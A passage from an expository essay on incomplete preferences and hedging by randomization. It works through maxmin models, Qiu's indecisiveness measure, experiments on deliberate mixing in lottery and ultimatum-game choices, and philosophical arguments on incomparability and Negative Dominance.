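The same two selves also make her favour certainty. She always takes a sure 41 dollars over P, because P is worth only 40 dollars to self 1. The next choice is between two even gambles, one giving 41 dollars or gamble Q and the other giving P or Q.

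| Option | Self 1 | Self 2 | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 dollars for sure | $41 | $41 | $41 |
| P | $40 | $60 | $40 |
| Even chance of 41 dollars or Q | $43 | $41.50 | $41.50 |
| Even chance of P or Q | $42.50 | $51 | $42.50 |

The option containing P now has the higher value. As in the Allais paradox, the sure sum is less appealing now that it is uncertain. Self 1 still prefers the option with 41 dollars, but self 2 is now the worst-off self under it. Because a different self is worst off under each option, she can do better by randomizing between them, and she takes the one containing P with probability 0.15.

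This is an instance of the link Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove between hedging and a bias towards certainty for an agent with finitely many selves. With infinitely many selves, an agent who randomizes for reasons other than ties still favours certainty in some choices, but an agent can favour certainty without randomizing for such reasons. Faruk Gul's theory of disappointment aversion, for example, allows for a bias towards certainty but satisfies betweenness, so a mixture is never strictly better than both of its components.

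An observer can rule out particular selves by watching the person choose between a lottery and a sure sum. If she ever picks the lottery when those are her only options, every one of her selves must find it at least as good as the sum. For example, suppose she takes gamble Q over a sure $41. A self with the utility function √x would value Q at only $40.50, so she can't have such a self. The observer can also find the lottery's exact value to her by raising the sure sum until she stops always picking the lottery.

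### Reading indecision from a single choice

Repeating a menu many times is slow, and the person's tastes might change in the meantime. Qiu (2019), in *Indecisiveness*, proposes letting her state the odds directly. Her options are x, such as 20 euros in a month, and a sure payment of y euros today. She chooses a number λ between 0 and 1, and gets x with probability λ and y otherwise. The experimenter repeats this with other values of y.

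If an agent has complete preferences and maximizes expected utility, she chooses λ = 1 when the payment y is low and λ = 0 when it is high. She has a reason to choose an intermediate λ at most once, when she is indifferent between x and y. In Qiu's model, where the agent applies a concave function φ to each self's expected utility and takes a weighted average of the results, a person with several selves changes λ gradually as y rises.

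Suppose the selves' utilities for x have mean m and variance σ², while every self gives the payment the same utility, Y. The variance measures how much the selves disagree about x, which is what Qiu means by indecisiveness. Caution is measured by a = −φ″(Y)/φ′(Y), in the same way that economists measure aversion to risk. For each self, let Δ be the utility of x minus the utility of y. At the best λ, the weighted average of φ′(Y + λΔ)Δ across the selves is zero, since otherwise a small change in λ would help. When Δ is small, we can approximate φ′ by a straight line, which gives

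λ ≈ (m − Y) / (a[σ² + (m − Y)²]),

provided that this lies between 0 and 1. Greater disagreement between the selves lowers λ, and so does greater caution. The formula has three unknowns, m, a and σ², so Qiu suggests that an experimenter can work out the variance from her choices at three different payments.

Qiu's numerical example, in which two equally weighted selves value x at 1 and 0, shows why this is risky. In the example, m is 0.5, the variance σ² is 0.25 and the agent's caution a is 1. Her exact best choices are λ = 0.201 when the payment is worth 0.45 and λ = 0.405 when it is worth 0.40. If we take m as known and put these choices into the formula, we get a caution of about −0.34 and a variance of about −0.74. Both have the wrong sign, although their product, 0.25, is correct. The estimates fail because caution and variance can be separated only through the small term (m − Y)², and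 the approximation leaves out other terms of about the same size. Near a tie, the method therefore measures only caution multiplied by disagreement. To separate the two, the experimenter would need to know the exact form of φ.

The method also works only if her caution is moderate. If we replace the concave function in the example, 1 − e^(−u), with 1 − e^(−10u), the agent becomes ten times as cautious, and her best λ for a payment worth 0.38 falls from 0.49 to 0.05. At the limit, where only the worst-off self counts, her best λ is 0 for any payment worth more than nothing, because any chance of x makes the self that gives x a utility of 0 worse off. She would look like someone with complete preferences, though her selves disagree as much as before. Cautious expected utility has the same implication, since mixing a lottery with a sure sum never helps under that rule.

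Finally, Qiu assumes that the selves' utilities are on a common scale, with each self assigning 0 to the worst outcome and 1 to the best. Qiu argues that these utilities can be compared because the selves all belong to one person, and cites Ken Binmore's view that a person can compare how she would fare in different roles in society. Even if that is right, it doesn't explain why the best outcome should count equally for every self. If it should count more for some selves than for others, the variance partly measures the choice of scale.

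Buying and selling prices may be more informative about a very cautious person. In an earlier version of the paper, Qiu shows that a cautious buyer worries that x may be worth little, while a cautious seller worries that it may be worth a lot. If every self values a payment at its amount, the agent in the example would pay at most 0.38 for x and sell it for no less than 0.62. If she were ten times as cautious, the prices would be 0.07 and 0.93. As she becomes more cautious, the gap widens and her willingness to mix disappears. But such a gap can have other causes, including a dislike of giving things up.

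## Do people randomize, and is hedging the reason?

In experiments, most people mix their answers when they get the chance, and many do so knowingly. It is harder to show that they mix to hedge. People may also mix because they lean only slightly one way, would rather not be responsible for the result, or think that spreading their choices is always prudent.

### The same question three times in a row

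Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, tested whether people vary their answers on purpose by telling them when a question was about to repeat. Their subjects, 80 undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles, chose between pairs of lotteries. In the first part, each student answered ten questions several times, with other questions in between and no warning of the repeats. Later, each answered seven of the ten again, three times in a row, this time knowing the questions would repeat. Only one round from these two parts, drawn at random, counted for payment, so a student who varied her answers across the three repetitions was in effect choosing a mixture of the two lotteries.

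In three of the ten questions, one lottery dominated the other, and in three more, one was clearly better without dominating. The other four were hard. One of these was a choice between an even chance of 10 or 90 tokens and a safer lottery that paid between 32 and 56 tokens (20 tokens were worth a dollar).

When the repeats were far apart, 90% of the students gave different answers to the same question at least once, and 71% did so when the repeats came in a row. Between 33% and 48% of them varied their answers to each hard question, but hardly anyone did so on the others. When a hard question was repeated in a row, the students typically spent seven seconds on it the first time and two seconds on each repeat, about as long as they needed to move the mouse. They seem to have settled on a plan and then carried it out.

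Agranov and Ortoleva also asked the students why. Of the 52 who varied their answers to a question repeated in a row and whose explanations two coders classified the same way, 41 said they had done it deliberately, six had changed their minds and one was indifferent. Around 70% of the 41 mentioned hedging, diversification or the riskiness of the lotteries. Diversifying is often sensible if you will be paid for all your choices, but it can be a mistake here because the students were paid for only one. One student who may have made this mistake wrote, "I wanted to increase my chances of getting more tokens with varied options".

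Three short follow-ups each asked a single question three times in a row. In the first, with stakes ten times higher, half of 26 students at the California Institute of Technology varied their answers. In the second, 47 students at the University of California, Irvine, chose between payments on different dates, and 34% varied their answers. The third question is closest to the worker's problem of how to split a bonus. Another 57 Irvine students chose either $13 each for themselves and two others, or $17 for themselves, $27 for one of the others and $1 for the other, and 42% varied their answers.

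If a person's tastes stay the same for a few seconds, these results count against theories in which people vary their answers only because their mood or circumstances change. Agranov and Ortoleva acknowledge that a model with a new random shock for each answer could still explain the results. Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025) add in *Why Is Choice Stochastic?* that announcing the repeats may have suggested to the students that the experimenters expected variety.

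Adamo and Coricelli, in *Deliberate Stochastic Choice*, repeated the experiment while recording mouse movements. They found that 84% of participants varied their answers when the repeats were far apart, and 65% did when the repeats came in a row. A mouse path that curves away from the chosen option is usually a sign of conflict. When the repeats came in a row, the paths became much straighter after the first answer, but when the repeats were far apart, the paths stayed about as curved. Adamo and Coricelli conclude that people plan their mixture at the first of several consecutive repeats. The straighter paths fit that account, though people may also move more directly once they have read a question. In the spaced repeats, 24% of participants varied their answers to some question in which one lottery dominated the other, compared with 6% in the original experiment, so at least some of the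 variation was probably error.

### Coins, sliders and university applications

People also randomize when an experimenter explicitly offers them a lottery. Agranov and Ortoleva describe an experiment by Philipp Kircher and colleagues in which one person could keep 7.50 euros and leave another with nothing, give each of them 5 euros, or choose a lottery between those two options. About a third chose the lottery.

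They also describe work by Nadja Dwenger, Dorothea Kübler and Georg Weizsäcker, in which between 15% and 53% of laboratory subjects chose lotteries over the available allocations. The same researchers studied applications to German universities, where applicants had to submit several rankings at once, knowing that only one would count. A significant fraction submitted rankings that contradicted each other, even where they had no strategic reason to. Dwenger and colleagues explain this by responsibility aversion, which means that people would rather not be the ones who decide. Someone with a single, complete ranking could feel that way too, so a taste for lotteries doesn't by itself show that she has conflicting selves.

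Adeney (2026), in *Motivating Mixtures*, reports that 94.4% of participants showed some preference for mixing in a 2022 experiment by Paul Feldman and John Rehbeck, which let people set the odds directly. Those who mixed more also tended to vary their answers more when they faced the same pair of lotteries repeatedly. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues report correlations of 0.33 and 0.42 for two of the pairs, so the link is real but fairly loose.

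The habit also seems stable. According to Adeney, a 2023 study by Marina Agranov, Paul Healy and Kirby Nielsen found that 52% of participants always mixed when a question was repeated consecutively and 17% never did. Adamo and Coricelli note that, in the same study, people who mixed when playing against others also tended to mix when choosing alone. This makes it less likely that people mix by accident, but the habit could still come from a lasting misunderstanding, such as a belief that varying one's choices helps.

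### Accepting an unfair offer some of the time

Ong and Qiu ran their ultimatum game with 96 receivers, and proposers could offer them half of 20 euros or less. Each receiver first said whether she would accept each whole-euro offer from 0 to 10. Then she went through the same offers again and used a slider to set the probability of accepting each one, in steps of ten percentage points. Finally, the computer drew one of the unequal offers, and she stated how much she would pay, up to 2 euros, to have her slider setting carried out instead of her original answer.

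Of the 96 receivers, 83 (86.5%) chose a real mixture for at least two of the eleven offers, and on average they did so for about five. An expected utility maximizer would have a reason to mix for at most one offer.

| Offer (euros) | Accepted outright | Chose a mixture | Median acceptance probability | Mean acceptance probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7% | 6% | 0 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 18% | 42% | 0 | 0.17 |
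| 3 | 25% | 64% | 0.1 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 34% | 65% | 0.3 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 50% | 70% | 0.55–0.6 | 0.53 |
| 6 | 64% | 65% | 0.7 | 0.61 |
| 7 | 84% | 59% | 0.8–0.9 | 0.76 |
| 8 | 94% | 46% | 1 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 99% | 7% | 1 | 0.98 |

(Ong and Qiu give two slightly different medians for the offers of 5 and 7 euros.)

Only 7% of receivers mixed when the offer was an even split, which gives neither self a reason to reject. So the slider alone doesn't explain why 65% or 70% mixed when the offers were moderately unfair.

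Acceptance probabilities rose with the offer, as Ong and Qiu's model predicts when the receiver is sensitive enough to inequality. They compared each receiver's answers for neighbouring offers and found that, for 99% of receivers, the probability rose or stayed level as the offer increased in at least eight of ten comparisons. But this is a weak test of hedging, because a receiver who never mixes and accepts everything above some amount would pass all ten, as would most people who are just more likely to accept a better offer.

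The model's formula for the best acceptance probability, k / (a + γ(20 − 2a)) for an offer of a euros, makes a stronger prediction that fits badly. Both the scale constant k and the sensitivity to inequality γ must be positive. When the offer rises from 4 to 7 euros, the probability is multiplied by (4 + 12γ)/(7 + 6γ), which is less than 2 however large γ is. But the median more than doubled, from 0.3 to at least 0.8. Fitting 0.3 and 0.8 would require k = −12 and γ ≈ −3.7, and a negative γ means that the fairness self enjoys inequality. With 0.9 in place of 0.8, k would be −9.

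The medians of 0.3 and 0.8 may come from different receivers, but the formula can't produce them even if each receiver had her own k and γ. No receiver following it could double her acceptance probability between the two offers, so the median couldn't double either. At least some receivers therefore weren't following the formula. The means don't rule it out in the same way, but they fit it poorly. If we choose k and γ to match the means at 4 and 7 euros, the predicted acceptance probability at 2 euros is 0.31, while the actual mean was 0.17.

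This counts against the formula more than against hedging in general. Suppose the fairness self's dislike of inequality grows with the square of the gap between the players. With k = 14.4 and a sensitivity of about 0.31, the best mixture then has exactly the right odds at 4 and 7 euros, but its prediction of about 0.4 at 5 euros is still too low.

Another pattern fits better with people stating how strongly they lean than with hedging. Ong and Qiu looked at the offers on either side of the point where each receiver switched from rejecting to accepting, which are a euro apart for someone who switches only once. On average, receivers set an acceptance probability of 0.32 at the last offer they had rejected and 0.64 at the first they had consistently accepted. If the slider measured how inclined a receiver was to say yes, we would expect it to pass one half where her answer changed. The maxmin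 model doesn't require the best acceptance probability to be one half at the switch. In the earlier example, it was already 0.63 at 4 euros, an offer the receiver would have rejected outright.

### Paying for the mixture

A person who leans slightly towards accepting should be content to accept, but if she will pay for a mixture, she seems to want the mixture itself. In Ong and Qiu's final stage, 31 of the 47 receivers (66%) who had chosen a mixture for the offer the computer drew would pay for it, and another eight wanted it only if it was free. The median payment among the 47 was 0.40 euros. Of the 49 receivers who had set the slider to 0 or 1 for the drawn offer, only four would pay anything.

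| Acceptance probability | Receivers | Would pay | Median payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1–0.3 | 19 | 13 | €0.20 |
| 0.4–0.6 | 10 | 9 | €0.80 |
| 0.7–0.9 | 18 | 9 | €0.10 |

The payments peak in the middle, as the model predicts. Each receiver priced only one offer, so the pattern across people is hard to explain as an attempt to please the experimenters.

Some receivers may instead have been willing to pay because they had changed their minds. The free alternative was the answer the receiver had given in the first stage, and she couldn't revise it. If she had rejected an offer and now wanted to accept it, buying the mixture was the only way to get any chance of doing so. Of the 31 who would pay, 22 had originally rejected the offer. Of these 22, four then set the probability of accepting at 0.7 or more, so they may well have been paying to undo their first answer. Another twelve set it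 between 0.1 and 0.3. They still leaned towards rejecting but would pay for a small chance of accepting, which looks more like a hedge.

Some receivers may also have paid to avoid responsibility. A receiver who accepts an insulting offer because a computer drew "accept" can tell herself that she didn't quite give in.

For choices between money lotteries, fewer people pay. Agranov and Ortoleva let students pay one token, worth five cents, to settle a choice by coin toss, and 29% did so at least once. 4% of the students bought a coin toss even when one lottery dominated the other, which is hard to defend on any theory. In a later experiment by Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, 56 of 221 participants, about a quarter, paid for a coin toss at least once. They took it only 4.5% of the time it was available. Many people may like a hedge between lotteries a little, but judging by these figures, few seem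 to value it at more than a few cents.

### Close calls

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues think most variation in people's answers has a simpler cause. When a person compares two options, her estimate of each one's value is slightly noisy. If one option is much better, the noise rarely matters, but if they are close, she will sometimes pick the worse one. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues call the difference in value the strength of preference.

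They point out that Agranov and Ortoleva's hard questions were also the close ones. The expected values of the two lotteries differed by at most 7.25 tokens in the hard questions and by at least 15 in the easy ones. Agranov and Ortoleva had concluded that differences in expected utility couldn't account for the variation, but their regression controlled for whether a question was hard, and that control absorbed most of the effect of closeness.

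To cover the range between hard and easy choices, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues gave 103 students in Zurich 37 pairs of lotteries, showing each pair four times but never twice in a row. The researchers used 20 other pairs to estimate each student's utility function. As expected, students varied their answers more when the two lotteries were closer in expected utility. In a second part, students could choose an urn with four balls, each standing for one of the two lotteries, so they could pick either lottery outright or mix the two in steps of a quarter. They chose mixed urns for about 25% of the pairs, again more often when the lotteries were close in expected utility.

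But a hedger should also mix most when the options are close. In the ultimatum model, the gain from mixing is largest when accepting and rejecting tie. So if people mix near ties, we can't tell whether they are hedging or just undecided. Closeness isn't enough to make people mix, either. One of Agranov and Ortoleva's questions offered 17 tokens for sure or an even chance of 17 or 18. The expected values differ by only half a token, yet just 6% of students ever varied their answers, compared with 39% to 51% for the hard questions. People vary when each option is better in some way. Hedging would explain this, but so would noise that mainly affects people when they have to trade one advantage against another.

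The Zurich students provide a better test, because a student's choice of urn shows which mixture she wants and her four earlier answers show what she did. In the 945 cases where a student picked a mixed urn, her earlier answers had matched its proportions only 15% of the time. Someone who randomized independently at the urn's odds would match them about 40% of the time. She would also give the same answer all four times in about 25% of cases, whereas the students did so in 61%.

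The mismatch also occurred in the other direction. The students had varied their answers for 716 pairs, but for 352 of these, almost half, they then chose an urn with only one kind of ball. The mixture they had apparently been creating by varying their answers was available for free.

So we can't treat ordinary inconsistency as a hidden preference for a mixture. But this result concerns unannounced repeats, where a student may not have realized that she could build a mixture. It doesn't show that the students who chose mixed urns had no reason to want them, and Alós-Ferrer and colleagues accept that some people prefer to randomize when the option is explicit.

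They then tried to change the strength of preference directly in an online experiment with 225 people. Participants saw each pair of lotteries twice, once with all payments cut in half by a "tax", and could always choose a free coin toss. The tax made the lotteries closer in value, and the share of coin tosses rose from 4.66% to 5.48%. The difference is statistically significant but tiny.

We wouldn't expect this rise from a cautious agent whose selves all have power utility functions, like √x and x^0.8, because halving every payment halves every self's certainty equivalent and leaves the best mixture the same. With other utility functions, the best mixture could change in either direction. The participants may also have cared less about the decision when less was at stake, and tossed a coin to save effort.

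### Offering people their own mixture

Someone who mixes because she prefers the mixture should choose it again when it appears as an option. Adeney tested this with 900 online participants. In the first part, each participant mixed 12 pairs of lotteries in proportions she chose. In the second, she saw some of her own mixtures again, each paired with one of the lotteries it was made from, and could mix again.

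Suppose the person with two job offers must choose between her best mixture and job B. If she is hedging, she should take the mixture every time, because it was her favourite when she had more mixtures to choose from. If she instead prefers B but sometimes picks A by mistake, the mixture is worth less to her than B, so she should choose B more often. If the choice is between the mixture and A, she should favour the mixture under both theories, but only hedging requires her to take it every time.

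Adeney counted an answer as fitting a strict preference for the mixture if it put at least 90% of the weight on the mixture, and as fitting noisy choice if it did not reverse the person's earlier leaning. One group used a slider in both parts. A second group did the same but learned before the second part that their own mixtures would reappear. A third group chose ten times between the two lotteries in each pair, and Adeney built their mixtures from those choices.

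| | Slider | Slider, with notice | Ten choices | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fits strict preference for the mixture | 14.8% | 23.7% | 11.4% | 18.2% |
| Fits noisy choice | 75.7% | 75.7% | 78.4% | 60–69% |
| Fits neither | 20.2% | 18.4% | 19.0% | 25–32% |

The percentages cover only cases in which a participant mixed lotteries and answered both parts. These cases make up about 40% of the paired answers in the first group. Participants in that group put all the weight on one lottery in about half of the first-part questions they answered, so those answers had no mixture to test.

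The columns add up to more than 100% because some answers fit both theories. In the first group, the overlap is about 11 percentage points, so most of the answers that fit hedging also fit noise. Random answers would fit noise so often because Adeney counts any later answer as consistent with noise if the person gave both lotteries equal weight in the first part. These cases make up 31% of the total.

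The theories' predictions differ most clearly when a participant has to choose between her mixture and the lottery to which she had given more than half the weight. Adeney's breakdown separates these cases. In the first group, 12% of the answers put at least 90% of the weight on the mixture, compared with 18% expected by chance, and 69% fitted noise, compared with 55% expected by chance. A looser test, which allows for hedgers who set the slider imprecisely, gives a similar result. Participants leaned towards the mixture in 31% of these cases and towards the original lottery in 56%.

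Some people may not have recognized their own mixtures, because Adeney displayed each one as a single new lottery. Telling people that a lottery was their own mixture raised the share of answers consistent with hedging from 14.8% to 23.7%, which is significantly above chance, so recognition seems to matter. But most of these answers were also consistent with noise. In the cases that best separate the theories, the share was 17%, about what chance would produce.

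Adeney dropped 224 of the 900 participants, nearly all because they failed one of two comprehension questions. This probably didn't hide much deliberate hedging, which requires people to understand the task. A more serious concern is that participants disliked lotteries with many possible payments, putting about three percentage points less weight on a lottery for each extra possible payment. A mixture usually has more possible payments than either lottery in it, so someone might have wanted a hedge in the first part and then avoided it in the second because it looked complicated.

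The lotteries may also have given people little to hedge. Their average payments were all close to 12 or 14 dollars, so a participant's selves could disagree only about risk and perhaps a couple of dollars. In addition, only one participant in five received a bonus.

People sometimes even make mixtures that no hedger would want. Adeney cites a 2024 experiment by John Rehbeck and Samuel Stelnicki in which participants could mix a larger and a smaller sum of money. More than 70% of the mixtures they made gave some chance of the smaller sum, though every self that likes money prefers the larger one. Perhaps people use a slider to express a view, or feel they ought to use the middle of it. An experiment that counts mixtures without including an obvious choice as a check could greatly overstate how often people hedge.

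### Hedging, or only mixing?

Most of these results show only that people mix. The 90% and 84% who varied their answers when the repeats were far apart may have been inconsistent. The 71% and 65% who varied them when the repeats came in a row were probably acting on purpose, but a mistaken belief in diversification would produce the same answers. The German applicants may have been avoiding responsibility, and people who build mixtures with a slider may be showing which option they lean toward.

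One result from Agranov and Ortoleva does fit cautious expected utility, which links hedging to a bias towards certainty. Students who violated expected utility in questions like the Allais paradox were more likely to vary their answers when the same question was repeated in a row, but the correlation was only 0.22 (p = 0.045). The correlation between these violations and buying the coin toss, which is closer to a deliberate hedge, was 0.16 and not statistically significant.

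The best evidence for hedging comes from Ong and Qiu's last stage, which is also the closest to Adeney's test. When the mixture was free, 39 of the 47 receivers who had made one preferred it to their own yes or no. But Adeney's participants usually leaned towards the lottery they had favoured over their mixture. Part of this difference may come from receivers who had changed their minds, and part from the display, since Ong and Qiu's screen showed each receiver both her earlier answers. The choices also differed in kind. A receiver who gets a low offer must give up either money or fairness, and she may care about both. Someone choosing between two lotteries that pay about 12 dollars on average has much less reason to feel torn. So the evidence against hedging is strongest for small gambles, and we can't infer much from it about people like the worker.

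Ong and Qiu's receivers may still have been avoiding responsibility. A test of regularity could help settle this. A receiver might mix between accepting and rejecting when she could also take a tolerable compromise, but always take the compromise once she could no longer reject. A simple wish to let the computer decide wouldn't explain that pattern. Ong and Qiu, Adeney, and Alós-Ferrer and colleagues offered people only two options to mix, so their experiments can't show whether anyone chooses this way.

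## Are preferences incomplete at all?

An agent who follows the maxmin rule can compare any two options, and any two mixtures of them. An observer who knows this complete ranking can predict everything the agent will choose without mentioning selves, so the incomplete preference behind the ranking may be unnecessary. Some critics go further and argue that nobody's preferences are incomplete, or that a rational person's can't be.

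### What a complete ranking leaves out

The person with two job offers, whose utilities are (9, 1) for job A and (2, 6) for job B, picks B if she has to take one outright. She also picks B with a small bonus over plain B. Both are strict preferences in her complete ranking, but she could defend only her preference for the bonus, since that is the only one her selves agree on.

Gilboa and colleagues build their two relations on this difference. The incomplete relation contains the choices that the agent can convince others she is right to make, and the complete relation contains those that others can't convince her are wrong. They liken justified preferences to statements provable from agreed facts and axioms. Her actual choices need no proof, as long as they don't contradict each other.

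They also argue that independence is more compelling for justified preferences than for choices. If someone can prove that x is at least as good as y, the proof extends to mixtures of x and y with any third option, by the usual argument for independence. A choice made without a proof may not extend to mixtures. For example, an agent who knows nothing about the odds of two opposite bets may treat them as equally good but still prefer an even mixture to either, as with Raiffa's coin. Independence requires her to be indifferent between the mixture and either bet, but it is hard to see what mistake anyone could point out to her.

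The person with the job offers violates independence in the same way. Her preference for B over A can reverse once each is mixed with something else, because a chance of A can serve as a hedge. Her preference for B with a bonus over plain B holds under every mixture, since both selves share it. An observer can therefore recover the comparisons on which her selves agree by using Cerreia-Vioglio's test, which keeps only the preferences that hold under every mixture.

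A critic can fairly answer that the complete ranking already contains all of this. That's right for predicting her choices, but the incomplete preference matters more to someone who wants to know what is good for her. Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, argue that choices people make while unsure of their preferences shouldn't count as evidence about their welfare. An employer who sees her take the bonus has good reason to think she is better off with it, but seeing her take B over A is no good reason to think she would be worse off with A.

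Someone may also have selves that don't affect her choices. Gilboa and colleagues note that, without the condition they call Caution, the set of probabilities that guides an agent's choices can be smaller than the set she can't rule out. If her choices satisfy independence, the smaller set contains just one probability distribution. Similarly, for tastes, a person might have several selves but always follow the same one. She would choose exactly as an ordinary expected utility maximizer does, and nobody could tell from her choices that she was torn, so complete choices are poor evidence of complete preferences.

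(Some people's choices may not form a ranking at all. Hiroki Nishimura and Efe Ok study what they call preference structures, which pair a transitive relation that may be incomplete with a complete relation that may not be transitive. This allows for someone who, when forced to choose, goes round in a circle.)

### Vague, unknown or on a par

When the worker can't rank two ways of splitting her bonus, she may have a complete ranking and not know what it is. Her selves are then guesses about her own preferences, and one of them is right. This would give her a better reason to be cautious, because she could make a mistake. But she could also give each guess a probability and maximize the average, and then she would never gain by tossing a coin. She might do better still by thinking for longer.

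John Broome argued in 1997 that apparent incomparability is really vagueness. Suppose we vary the salary of job A from very low to very high. A is clearly worse than job B at the lowest salaries and clearly better at the highest, with a zone in between where neither seems better. If the jobs are incomparable there, the zone presumably has blurred edges. Near its upper edge, it is false that B is better than A, and neither true nor false that A is better than B. Broome holds that A is better in such a case, because "B is better" is false and "A is better" is not. But then it is true that A is better, so the edge isn't blurred after all. He concludes that if the zone has blurred edges, it contains only borderline cases of "better than" and no incomparable options.

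The weak point is the step from "not false" to "true". This step would be plausible if one of the two jobs had to be better, but near the edge it is also not false that the jobs are incomparable. Someone who believes in incomparability can say that it is unclear whether one job is better or the two are incomparable, and that we don't have to pick one of these descriptions.

In 2023 Cian Dorr, Jacob Nebel and Jake Zuehl defended a more general claim about comparative expressions such as "taller", "funnier" and "better". They argued that whenever such an expression applies to two things, one of them is at least as tall, funny or good as the other, and that some plainly valid inferences depend on this. If they are right, either the unequal split or the even split is at least as good as the other. The worker's preferences could still be incomplete, because she could believe that one split must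 be better, have no idea which, and prefer neither.

Ruth Chang draws another conclusion from the small-improvement argument. She agrees that two options can fail to be equally good even when neither is better, but she thinks they may still be comparable. She calls such options "on a par". Her best-known example compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Mozart is clearly more creative than some very bad sculptor, and we can imagine a series of sculptors, each slightly better than the last, that runs from the bad one to Michelangelo. If no small improvement can turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable. The familiar problem with this argument is that similar reasoning would show that everyone is bald, since one hair never seems to make the difference between bald and not bald.

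These views make little difference to someone who has to choose, because she needs a completion either way. Options on a par are still incomparable in the sense used so far. If her preferences are vague, we can treat each precise ranking compatible with them as a self and apply the unanimity rule.

### Two sealed envelopes

Incomplete preferences also conflict with some attractive principles about lotteries. Caspar Hare described one such conflict, now called the opaque sweetening problem, in 2010. Here is a version with the two jobs.

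The offers of job A and job B are in two sealed envelopes, and a coin toss decided which offer went in which envelope. Someone then adds a voucher, worth 0.1 to each self, to the left envelope. The person may take either envelope and decides by unanimity. The voucher is too small to settle the comparison between the jobs.

The left envelope is equally likely to hold A with the voucher or B with the voucher, and the right one is equally likely to hold plain A or plain B. Her selves expect 5.6 and 3.6 from the left envelope and 5.5 and 3.5 from the right, so both prefer the left. But if she looked inside, she would find either A with the voucher on the left and B on the right, or B with the voucher on the left and A on the right, and she can't compare the contents in either case. She therefore knows that she wouldn't prefer the left envelope if she looked, which makes it odd to prefer it now.

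The puzzle doesn't arise if her preferences are complete. If she were indifferent between the jobs, she would prefer the left envelope whichever job it contained. If she clearly preferred B, she would want the envelope containing B, but since she wouldn't know which one that was, she would take the left one for the voucher.

Hare concludes that she should take the voucher. The Vagueness Sure Thing, a principle studied by Paola Manzini and Marco Mariotti, implies that she has no preference. It says that if x can't be compared with y, and z can't be compared with w, then a mixture of x and z can't be compared with a mixture of y and w in the same proportions. Lederman rejects this principle because of cases like the envelopes, where one lottery gives the same chances of something better. His own principle, Negative Dominance, lets her take the voucher. It requires only that some possible prize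 in the left envelope be better than some possible prize in the right, and A with the voucher is better than plain A.

### From four gambles to two trades

Negative Dominance causes trouble for the consumer with no settled exchange rate between apples and oranges. Suppose she prefers more fruit to less and can't compare any trade of one fruit for the other with making no trade. A gamble in which only one kind of fruit varies creates no conflict, so suppose she values it at its average. Three steps then follow from Independence. Each lottery in the table gives its outcomes equal chances, and the numbers are changes in apples and oranges.

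| Step | Possible outcomes | Compared with no change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 0), (−4, 0), (0, 4), (0, −4) | Equally good |
| 2 | (4, 0), (−4, 4), (0, 4), (4, −4) | Better |
| 3 | (−2, 4), (4, −2) | Better |

A fair coin flip that wins or loses her four apples is as good as no bet, and so is one that wins or loses her four oranges. By independence, an even chance of getting either flip is also as good as no bet, which gives step 1. Step 2 adds four oranges to the outcome where she loses apples and four apples to the outcome where she loses oranges. By independence again, this makes the lottery better.

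Two of the outcomes in step 2, (0, 4) and (−4, 4), differ only in apples, so she values an even chance of them at (−2, 4). Likewise, she values an even chance of (4, 0) and (4, −4) at (4, −2). So in step 3 she prefers an even chance of two trades to no trade, although she doesn't prefer either trade alone to no trade. This violates Negative Dominance, so she has to give up at least one of the assumptions.

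Lederman argues that the conflict remains when the consumer is willing to make some trades. Suppose self 1 values an apple as much as one orange and self 2 values it as much as two. If she gives up 11 oranges for 10 apples, self 1 loses the equivalent of one orange and self 2 gains nine. If she gives up 10 apples for 19 oranges, self 1 gains nine and self 2 loses one. The selves disagree about each trade, but if a coin toss decides which one she makes, each self gains the equivalent of four oranges on average.

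Someone who finds both independence and Negative Dominance compelling can use this to argue for completeness, since an agent that maximizes a single expected utility satisfies both. Lederman instead gives up independence and proves that a fairly strong theory without it is consistent. In his view, averaging each fruit separately loses information about which gains come with which losses. A coin toss between (4, −2) and (−2, 4) has the same averages as a toss between (4, 4) and (−2, −2). Someone might reasonably want the second toss, for its chance of gaining four of each fruit, but not the first.

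### The hedge breaks the principle too

The maxmin hedger violates Negative Dominance with just two jobs. She strictly prefers her best mixture to B, but the mixture can only give her B itself or A, which she ranks below B.

She can't defend herself by saying that her ranking is now complete. Lederman points out that, for complete preferences, Negative Dominance requires only that one lottery be at least as good as another if every possible outcome of the first is at least as good as every possible outcome of the second. He thinks every plausible theory of complete preferences satisfies this very weak requirement. The maxmin rule violates it by ranking the mixture above B, even though B is at least as good as every possible outcome of the mixture. She also can't say that violating Negative Dominance lets her keep independence, as it does under the unanimity rule, because the maxmin rule violates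 independence too.

Negative Dominance rules out every hedge between options whose results are certain, because a hedge has to score higher than the best single option but can't produce a better result than that option does. The receiver who sometimes accepts an unfair offer violates the principle too, and so does the worker who asks her employer to decide by lottery.

Hedging between gambles over money, by contrast, is compatible with Negative Dominance. Under cautious expected utility, the person choosing between P, which paid 100 or 20 dollars, and Q, which paid 50 dollars or nothing, preferred a mixture of the two. Negative Dominance allows this because the mixture can pay 100 dollars, which is more than P's lower payment and more than anything Q pays. Every self's certainty equivalent for a lottery lies between the lottery's lowest and highest payments. So if one gamble's worst payment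 is at least as high as another's best, the cautious agent never ranks the second gamble higher.

This could count against hedging between jobs or against the principle. Machina's mother, who would rather toss a coin than give her treat directly to either child, seems to violate the principle too, and most people would side with her. But she can say that a treat won in a fair toss is a better outcome than one given without a toss. If we describe the outcomes that way, the coin toss leads to something better, and she satisfies the principle.

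The person with the job offers can say the same only if she cares about having given both jobs a chance. If she doesn't, the principle seems more secure than the hedge, which depends on averages that neither self will receive.

Those averages would mean more if she faced the choice repeatedly. Suppose a freelancer takes one contract a week, and the contracts have the same utilities as the two jobs. If each self's utilities add up over the year, she can take the well-paid kind about a third of the time and give both selves around 4.33 a week. This doesn't violate Negative Dominance, because a year of mixed contracts is an outcome that she prefers to a year of B. But she doesn't need a die to get this mix, since she can take the well-paid kind every third week.

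### Letting people say "I don't know"

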